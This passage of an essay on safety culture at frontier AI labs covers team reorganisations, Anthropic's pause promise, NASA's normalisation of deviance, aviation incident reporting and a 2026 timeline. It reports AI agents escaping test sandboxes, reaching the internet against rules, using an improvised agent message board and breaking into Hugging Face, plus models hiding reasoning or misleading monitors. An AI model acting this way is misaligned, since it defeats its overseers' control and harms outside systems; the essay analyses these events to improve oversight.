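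Labs set their deadlines partly in response to rivals. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition leaves AI companies little reason to add safety controls on their own. The executives who set the deadlines therefore face the same incentive as the engineer in the example, because they lose more by spending an hour on caution when a competitor's output earns more.

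### Closing the safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams that might have pushed back against release dates. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team disbanded in May 2024 after both its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and the company said it was spreading the work across its other teams. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that it was fine for safety standards to delay releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*.

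In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its small mission alignment team, which helped staff and the public understand the company's purpose. The company called this a routine reorganisation. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and announced in July that he was leaving. In the same month OpenAI merged its safety teams into its research division.

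The third case is in dispute. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, at the end of July, only weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before its share sale. A spokesperson then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both sides agree on this division of the work, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

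Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of job design gives a reason to worry about merging safety teams into teams that build models. Safety work is hard to measure, and a separate team can do it on a flat salary with no release to deliver. In a team that the company judges by its models, safety work competes with output for each person's hours. If safety staff keep their own managers, goals and promotion decisions after a merger, the theory gives no reason to expect them to do less safety checking.

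A separate team can also be easy to ignore. Leike's team had its own name and mission but still ran short of computing power. Safety researchers who sit with the model builders hear about risky plans earlier and may find them easier to change. Merging the two groups can therefore be a sincere attempt to make safety part of everybody's job, as Rickover wanted in the Navy.

Employees have to guess what a reorganisation means for safety, and they judge a policy by what the company does. After three reorganisations in just over two years, many will guess the worst. OpenAI was also pausing training in August, at what it described as great cost. The pause is the more convincing signal, because a company that cared only about its release dates would not have chosen it. OpenAI could make a reorganisation easier to interpret by publishing, before and after, how many people work on safety, how much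 computing power they have, and who can stop a release.

### Making the check cheaper

In the earlier example, once output pays 16 an hour, the lab could give the engineer a tool that doubles the speed of checking. Checks that used to take an hour would then take half an hour and cost the engineer 8 in lost pay. That is the same as before the raise, so the engineer would go back to doing the original six hours' worth of checks.

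| Arrangement | Hours spent checking | Work done, in hours at the old speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output pays 16, nothing else changes | 2 | 2 | The lab doesn't see what it has lost |
| Each logged hour of checking also pays 8 | 6 | 6 at most | People can log hours without looking hard |
| The lab sets aside six hours in which output doesn't count | 6 | 6 at most | Managers can take the hours back before a deadline |
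| A tool doubles the speed of checking | 3 | 6 | The tool may miss what a person would notice |

Setting time aside works in the example because the engineer likes checking. Even the sixth hour is worth 8 to them, so they have no reason to sit idle. If staff didn't care about faults, the lab would pay for six hours of attendance and get no checking. The time also has to appear in the release plan. At Texas City, managers skipped critical repairs because there was "no time" left in a maintenance schedule that had not allowed for finding faults.

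A lab can decide months ahead what a model must pass before release and what happens if it fails, so that it doesn't have to make those decisions in the last week, when delay is most expensive. This approach can fail if the lab doesn't follow its own rules. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has blown past its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that the models that hacked Hugging Face may have reached a risk category in which OpenAI's policies should already have forced it to hold back. A limit is of little use if nobody tests the model against it in time, or if the people facing the deadline decide whether the model has crossed it. BP's rules, for example, required a safety review before the fatal restart, but nobody carried one out.

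Promotion credit rewards safety work without paying for each piece separately. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his thinking moved from pay for performance to the many non-financial instruments that firms use. A promotion committee can read how someone redesigned a sandbox and ask colleagues whether it helped, which injury rates and counts of completed forms can't show. These judgements are open to favouritism, and committees may still prefer the person whose model is well known. Engineers will judge whether safety work counts by looking at who got promoted last year.

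Quicker procedures have the fewest drawbacks, because they help both committed and indifferent engineers and use up less of the compliance budget. If an engineer makes ten access requests a day, cutting each from three minutes to ten seconds saves nearly half an hour, which may be enough time to follow the next rule. A lab could also look for old steps to drop whenever it adds a new one. A lab can't shorten a procedure this way when delay is its purpose, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait. It can only make the wait easier for the people who observe it, by moving their deadlines back two weeks and giving them other useful work in the meantime.

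## Loyalty to the mission

Some engineers at frontier labs would accept a two-week wait for a review even if their deadline stayed the same and they got no other help, because they took the job to make advanced AI safer. Mission identity means seeing an organisation's stated purpose as part of who one is. It can lead an engineer to wait for a review late at night, when nobody would notice a shortcut. It can also make the shortcut look justified, because the mission is urgent, a less careful company may build advanced AI first, and the people taking the shortcut think of themselves as careful.

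The earlier model of compliance shows how loyalty to the mission can lead an engineer either to follow the review rule or to skip it. Suppose a committed engineer would give up $1,500 to follow the rule for its own sake. Waiting for review costs $1,200 in delayed work, so the engineer waits even with no chance of getting caught skipping it. Then a rival with weaker safeguards announces a strong model, and the engineer starts to think that every delay helps the wrong company win. If preventing that is worth $800, waiting now costs $2,000, more than the $1,500 the engineer would give up, so the engineer skips the review while still caring about faulty models as much as before.

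### Devotion and its side effects

In 2009 the management researchers Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson published a study of zookeepers, who are often well educated and poorly paid. It was based on interviews and a survey of 982 zookeepers at 157 zoos. Those who saw the work as a calling were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and they also held their zoo to a higher standard. The survey can't show that the sense of calling caused these attitudes. A lab that recruits people for its mission can probably expect them to put up with inconvenient safety rules and to object loudly when management seems to betray the mission.

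Devotion may also make people willing to do wrong for their organisation. Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell (2010) asked employees whether they would, for example, exaggerate a product's quality to customers or hide damaging information from the public if it helped their company. In two surveys, people who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. These employees may have expected the company to reward them later.

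In three studies in China and the United States, Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon (2016) found more generally that employees who identified more with their organisation were more willing to act unethically for it, apparently because they found ways to excuse the act. The link was stronger among people who thought competition in their industry was fierce, as it is in AI. One study was an experiment, which is better evidence of cause than a survey, but it used invented scenarios and so measured only what people thought they would do.

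After doing good, people can also feel they have earned some leeway, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave Princeton students a hiring decision in which the best applicant was a woman or a black man. Students who had chosen that applicant were then more willing to say that a different job would suit a man or a white person better. This happened even when the person receiving the second answer did not know about the first. By analogy, an engineer who has spent a year building safety tests might feel entitled to skip a review.

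Later tests have given moral licensing weak support. A 2015 analysis by Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies and found a fairly small effect, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. The same group had failed three times to reproduce another well-known licensing experiment. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected the pooled results for the tendency of journals to publish positive findings, one method cut the effect to 0.18 and another left no effect. People also often follow one good act with another, so a lab has little reason to expect its safety-minded staff to be worse at following rules. The evidence on identification and competition gives more reason for concern.

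### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments, and the designers expected no hot gas to damage them. NASA came to accept such damage in steps:

1. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into an O-ring. Tests showed that rings with deeper cuts still sealed, so they judged the damage acceptable.
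2. In 1982 NASA formally recorded that if the first ring in a joint failed, the second might not work as a backup. The next year it waived its own requirement for a backup.
3. More flights came back with damage. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, engineers found soot that had blown past the first ring.
4. That summer, after gas burned right through a ring in a different joint, a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for every flight that followed.
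5. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The next day Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, so a compliance audit would have found little wrong. Engineers reported the damage, analysed it and took it through formal reviews. Each review started from the level of damage the last one had accepted, so nobody ever had to decide whether to fly with burnt seals in general.

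Vaughan also argued that NASA's engineering culture required numerical evidence, and Thiokol's engineers could not prove with numbers that cold made the joints worse. They had the data but discussed mainly the flights with damage, some of which had launched in warm weather. The full record showed damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged was about one in 300.

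Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to NASA's habit of treating a successful flight as proof that the risk was acceptable. He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The commission blamed pressure more directly than Vaughan did, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". The two explanations are compatible, because years of accepting damage had left the engineers without an agreed limit to point to when they came under pressure.

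NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and knocked a hole in the left wing, and the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures, although the shuttle's requirements did not allow it. Staff had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and managers had asked for a study but let the next flights go ahead.

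A launch date added to the pressure on NASA, which had promised to finish a core stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. The board also blamed a "can-do" culture left over from the Moon landings, which made people slow to admit that the agency had too little money and time to do what it had promised. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who wanted pictures of the wing had to show that it was unsafe, although the usual requirement is to show that a flight is safe.

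Vaughan helped write the board's report, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation. Both inquiries looked only at disasters. Between the two accidents, the shuttle flew 87 times without losing a crew, under much the same can-do culture. NASA's case shows how loyal, rule-following experts can drift into danger, but we can't estimate from it how often they do.

At an AI lab, the equivalent of a scorched O-ring is a model that behaves unexpectedly in testing. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, from Astral Codex Ten, quotes a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and the account does not explain what staff did about it. A lab could guard against drift by comparing each surprise with what engineers expected before the first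 test, and by making every waiver expire unless somebody argues for it again.

### The race to the top

Anthropic bases its strategy on the idea that a company that cares about safety should be among the leaders in AI. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". According to Amodei, other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and rivals copy responsible practices because these attract the best staff. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry, in Amodei's view.

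Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, X. Whenever one of these candidates accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". Mission identity could therefore improve safety at companies the recruit never joins.

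Some outside evidence supports this. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and soon took up much the same work at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) read the move as a sign that a commitment to safety was becoming a factor in the competition for talent. Companies also copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had done so by early 2026. However, publishing a framework costs much less than holding back a model, so the copying is weaker evidence of what companies will do when safety is expensive.

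Amodei is the only source for the story about recruits, and he has an interest in believing it. thezvi suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rival companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. He welcomes the effect overall, but argues that Anthropic is also pulling others into a faster race to build superintelligence.

Amodei accepts part of that objection, conceding that a leader can pull others upward with more force and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, citing the revenue and parts of its lead that it gave up for the mission. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried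 enough to delay selling shares. Karpf expects the company to revise its good intentions whenever they get in its way.

The race to the top makes it hard for an engineer to tell loyalty to safety from loyalty to the company. If Anthropic's lead is good for the world, anything that protects the lead can look like safety work, including meeting a release date.

### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a promise that tested this strategy. It defined capability levels, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and matched each with a set of safeguards. If a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to stop training it or hold back its release. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped the promise.

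Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main reason for a developer not to pause alone. If others carried on with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This is the engineer's argument about a careless rival, applied to a whole company. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

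Anthropic also described practical problems. Tests had proved too weak to show clearly whether a model had reached a level. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone, and the research organisation RAND had judged the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

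The old promise may have made Anthropic less honest. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered great expense or a pause. A company that pays a bonus for reporting few injuries creates a similar incentive. They also note that the promise always had an escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

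The new policy kept the existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic still promises to delay development where necessary if it clearly leads and no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive, which is roughly how most lab employees would describe the industry now. Anthropic itself decides which of these situations it is in.

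Critics objected most to how Anthropic had let people understand its old promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reprints a comment in which Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Habryka thought employees benefited from such assurances, which made working at Anthropic more acceptable to people who worried about AI. If he is right, the promise served as a kind of licence, though the psychology experiments on moral licensing don't test anything like it.

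Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, had always considered the policy empty. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how governments would behave and that the new commitments "still have some heft". Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to answer for breaking its word. Williams and Freund also came to prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep, although they feared that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

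Anthropic had made an earlier change on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its stricter safeguards, which it first activated that month. The standard no longer had to stop skilled employees from stealing model weights, because the company thought too few employees could do so to affect the risk much. A critic complained that month in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic had reasons for each revision, as NASA did for each waiver. But Anthropic published its revisions with a list of changes, so critics could compare them with the original, which outsiders could hardly do with NASA's O-ring reviews.

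That openness also separates the company's decision from an engineer's secret exception. Anthropic changed its rule in public, with its board's approval, much as a platoon leader reports a change of plan. An engineer may still draw the simpler lesson that a safety promise can be dropped when the disadvantages of keeping it are too great.

Later events weakened the most cynical reading. In April thezvi wrote that he would admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The company paused some training that summer, and staff it had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). No incident forced its November pause. Anthropic made these pauses after it had stopped promising to, but it was ahead of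 its rivals by then, and nobody knows what it would do if it were behind.

### Why the letter asked for help

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, and almost a quarter kept their names off the public list.

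The letter was less of a revolt than its size suggests. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, without asking any employer to stop work. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies endorsed the letter. Amodei's name was missing when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, first saw the letter, but it appeared soon afterwards. Alexander guessed that Amodei had waited to avoid pressuring his staff. He also thought there was a 30% chance that the companies themselves were behind the letter and let others present it publicly.

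Alexander doubts that one lab stopping alone would achieve much. He estimates that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and thinks progress might even speed up if its staff and computers went to the leading rival. If the most cautious lab stopped, it would also lose its influence over everybody else.

That argument can describe two situations that need different remedies. The table gives invented values for one of two labs, lab A, with higher numbers for outcomes its staff prefer.

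| What the labs do | If A's staff mainly want to win | If A's staff mainly want AI to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |

When A's staff mainly want to win, racing is better for them whether B slows down (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma when both labs are in the same position, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real labs. Only an outside authority that punishes racing would change the outcome. When A's staff mainly want safety, they prefer to slow down if they trust B to do the same, so simply showing that both labs are willing to slow down helps.

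The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Alexander quotes, thought the letter's main purpose was to create this shared knowledge. Mission identity can turn the first situation into the second, but it can't supply the trust, because staff who care about safety still get the worst result if they slow down alone. The letter also covered only American companies well, and its signatories had no comparable promise from Chinese ones.

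### Resigning and organising

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be as responsible.

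If Coxon is right about Anthropic, its employees have internalised the purpose of safety and that purpose is helping to drive the race, so explaining the dangers again would not slow them down. He is one former employee giving his impression of two large companies, but some colleagues who stayed confirmed parts of it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that senior employees were the most worried.

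Coxon also gave up money, the kind of sacrifice Bunderson and Thompson found among zookeepers. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. That makes his warning more credible than one from somebody who had already been paid.

His resignation encouraged others to organise. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week. It aims to strengthen safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reported. Mishkin suggested that people might consider leaving, and that those who stayed should ask how to use their leverage. Two people also told the newspaper that the companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

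On 24 November Axios reported new disputes inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Employees disagreed about whether to release future models or keep them internal, and some wanted training to stop. Their worries included models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to please the people monitoring them, according to summaries by Daily Sabah and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

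Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* described the dispute as one between worried workers and managers intent on keeping their place in the AI race. The division seems less clear in the reports, since some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems and several executives had called for slower progress. Unnamed sources who talk to journalists are also likely to be among the most worried.

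### What happens when cautious people leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who dislike how an organisation is changing can leave or complain, and that loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. He also warned that the people who care most about quality, who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first.

Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a risky exception, and three researchers chosen at random examine each request. The chance that at least one of them would object is 66%. If ten of those 30 resign and only one of their ten replacements would object, the chance falls to 51%, even though the written procedure hasn't changed. If the lab instead had a few people with a record of finding problems examine every request, resignations could do more damage, because those people might be among those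 who leave.

OpenAI's experience fits Hirschman's worry. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from the company, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 staff working on long-term AI risks had left within months. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial. Two years later, its models were breaking into other companies. The departures can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had been gaining safety researchers and its models also broke into outside systems during tests.

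Resignations seem to have had very different effects at different times. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" and suggesting that it was hard to make an organisation's principles guide its actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Coxon's post, by contrast, had more than 115 million views within days, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same week.

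Amodei may already have been working on the essay, so the timing doesn't prove that the resignation caused it. Since February, the Hugging Face break-in had also made the danger concrete, and Coxon's colleagues had backed him publicly while keeping their jobs. Their support meant that readers could not easily dismiss him as one disgruntled employee, and because they stayed, people with his views could still influence what happened next from inside the company.

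People who leave a lab can also be useful elsewhere. Outside evaluators, regulators and journalists need people who know how labs work, and the companies' plan to admit outside evaluators depends on finding enough people with that knowledge. A researcher who moves to a more careful lab contributes to the race to the top. A researcher who leaves AI altogether no longer puts that knowledge to use, and if the most worried people are also the most likely to leave the field, both the labs and their overseers lose them.

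Staying has drawbacks too. Somebody who stays to restrain a company may spend years helping it build the thing they fear, and can always find a reason to save their objections for a more important moment. Protest from inside also causes confusion. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, though a company whose safety researchers can change its policy may be what the public needs.

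Hirschman thought that managers listen to complaints more carefully when they believe the complainers might leave. That gives the few dozen researchers a lab can hardly replace far more influence than a new engineer who objects to an exception. The new engineer depends on the lab having some way to take objections seriously even when no one is threatening to leave.

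## Reporting problems and being heard

Reporting a fault is a form of safety participation. Before a warning can prevent harm, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices the problem.
2. That person judges it worth raising.
3. They feel safe enough to raise it.
4. The warning reaches somebody with authority over the work.
5. The person with authority acts on it.

If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Perfecting any one step raises that only to 41%. If managers act on just one warning in ten, no hotline or training course can raise the overall rate above 10%. A lab therefore has to find out which step is stopping its warnings before it chooses a remedy.

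### Where warnings stop

Whether a problem gets noticed depends on who is looking. For example, a researcher who tracks a model's rising test scores may never read the record of how the model achieved them.

People often decide whether to raise a problem by watching how others react. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room through a vent. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³). Students saw that the others looked calm and concluded that the smoke was harmless. These students were strangers, and colleagues may talk more, but 30 people staying silent after an alert in a chat channel could reassure each other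 in the same way.

People also withhold warnings out of fear or a sense of futility. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Many worried about being seen as complainers, and some thought speaking up would change nothing.

Warnings from outsiders can fail in the same places. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, told The New York Times that his team used OpenAI's official programme to report a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats, and that the report stalled until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI that they could break into its systems. The security chief wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised and the company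 paid them $6,500. OpenAI says it acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report.

### Better teams, more recorded errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer medication errors. In a study published in 1996, she surveyed staff in eight hospital units about their managers and teamwork, while investigators recorded errors by checking patients' charts and asking staff. The units with better leadership had more recorded errors. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

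Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were simply more willing to talk about mistakes. She sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed errors, and his ranking closely matched the recorded rates.

The study covered only eight units and can't rule out that the better-led ones also made more errors, but it gives managers a reason to distrust a low error count. A team that reports no sandbox incidents for a year may be careful, or it may not be reporting the incidents it has. A bonus for having few incidents would make underreporting more likely.

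Edmondson's earlier research was in hospitals, but her 1999 study covered 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, and measured it with questions such as whether teammates hold mistakes against people. Members of teams that scored higher asked for help and discussed errors more, and outsiders who knew the teams' work rated those teams more highly. Success may also make people feel safe, so the survey can't show which came first.

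Psychological safety is different from friendship. Edmondson pointed out that a close group may be reluctant to disagree, and an engineer may not want to spoil a launch because they are fond of the colleagues behind it. Rank also affects how safe people feel speaking up. In a 2006 study of 23 intensive-care units for newborns, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson found that doctors generally felt safer than nurses, and nurses safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated comments. A lab's most famous researchers are probably poor judges of how easy it is for a new engineer to object.

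A team whose members talk freely may still not share what it knows outside the team. A warning needs a reporting channel to reach people who have never met the person raising it, and aviation has had one since the 1970s.

### Pilots who report themselves

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

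The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the sender with questions. They then remove the name and return the identifying part of the report, stamped with the date, as proof of reporting. They alert the FAA, manufacturers or airports to hazards, and NASA publishes many of the anonymous reports in a searchable database.

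A report doesn't erase a violation. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule and record the finding, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no accident or crime and did not reveal that the pilot was unfit to hold a licence.
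- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

FAA rules prevent the agency from using safety reports sent to NASA as evidence for penalties, except reports about accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

The earlier compliance model explains why reporting appeals to pilots. Suppose a pilot has drifted off the assigned altitude, the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000. The expected penalty is $2,000. Filing a report removes that penalty without making discovery more likely, so even a selfish pilot has a reason to file one. If pilots had to report to the FAA itself, with no waiver, reporting would raise the chance of losing $20,000 from 10% to 100%.

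NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received well over a million reports, but a rising number may only mean that more people know about it. No one can say how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades and no comparable country-wide group of pilots went without it.

A model's escape at one AI lab is a warning to all the others, but as with airlines in 1974, no neutral body routinely collects such warnings. METR's May 2026 survey of four companies documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has since urged companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Labs have more secrets to protect than airlines do, so a body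 collecting their reports would need to remove technical details as well as names.

### Where to draw the line

The FAA's exceptions for deliberate violations reflect an idea that safety researchers call just culture. The psychologist James Reason described it in 1997 as an atmosphere of trust in which an organisation encourages people to provide safety information and everyone knows which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. People learn to hide their mistakes if every one is punished, but an organisation shouldn't forgive everything either, because careful people would conclude that their care doesn't matter.

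David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned this into a method that many hospitals adopted. The method distinguishes honest mistakes, risky habits that people drift into, and recklessness, or consciously ignoring a serious risk. Suppose model weights end up on an unprotected disk. If an engineer saved them there after misreading a confusing menu, the lab should reassure the engineer and fix the menu. If the whole team saves copies there because access requests take too long, the lab should explain the danger and speed up the requests. An engineer who turned off an alarm to make the copy, knowing what the alarm was for, deserves punishment.

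Reason also recommended a substitution test: would other people with the same training probably have done the same thing in the same situation? If so, punishing the person who erred will mostly teach the others to keep quiet.

In 2001, a new Danish law protected aviation staff who reported their own mistakes, except in cases such as gross negligence. Denmark's air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year. In the first year under the law they filed more than 900, so a great deal had evidently been going unreported.

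Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects that no fixed line separates error from recklessness. Somebody has to draw one, usually after the harm, when the warning signs look obvious. The manager who draws it may also have written the confusing menu. A lab could reduce the problem by publishing examples of both error and recklessness in advance and having someone outside the engineer's chain of command decide. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that colleagues have since been "afraid of raising safety concerns".

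### Eight weeks of signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The company published two accounts on 26 August, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a plainer summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they show that staff noticed signs of trouble several times before the break-in.

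| 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged odd network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
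| 5 July | Responders found that somebody had taken control of an internal software service, which had crashed the night before | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew passwords and told the supplier about the flaw |
| 7 July | | The hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
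| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff investigated and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |
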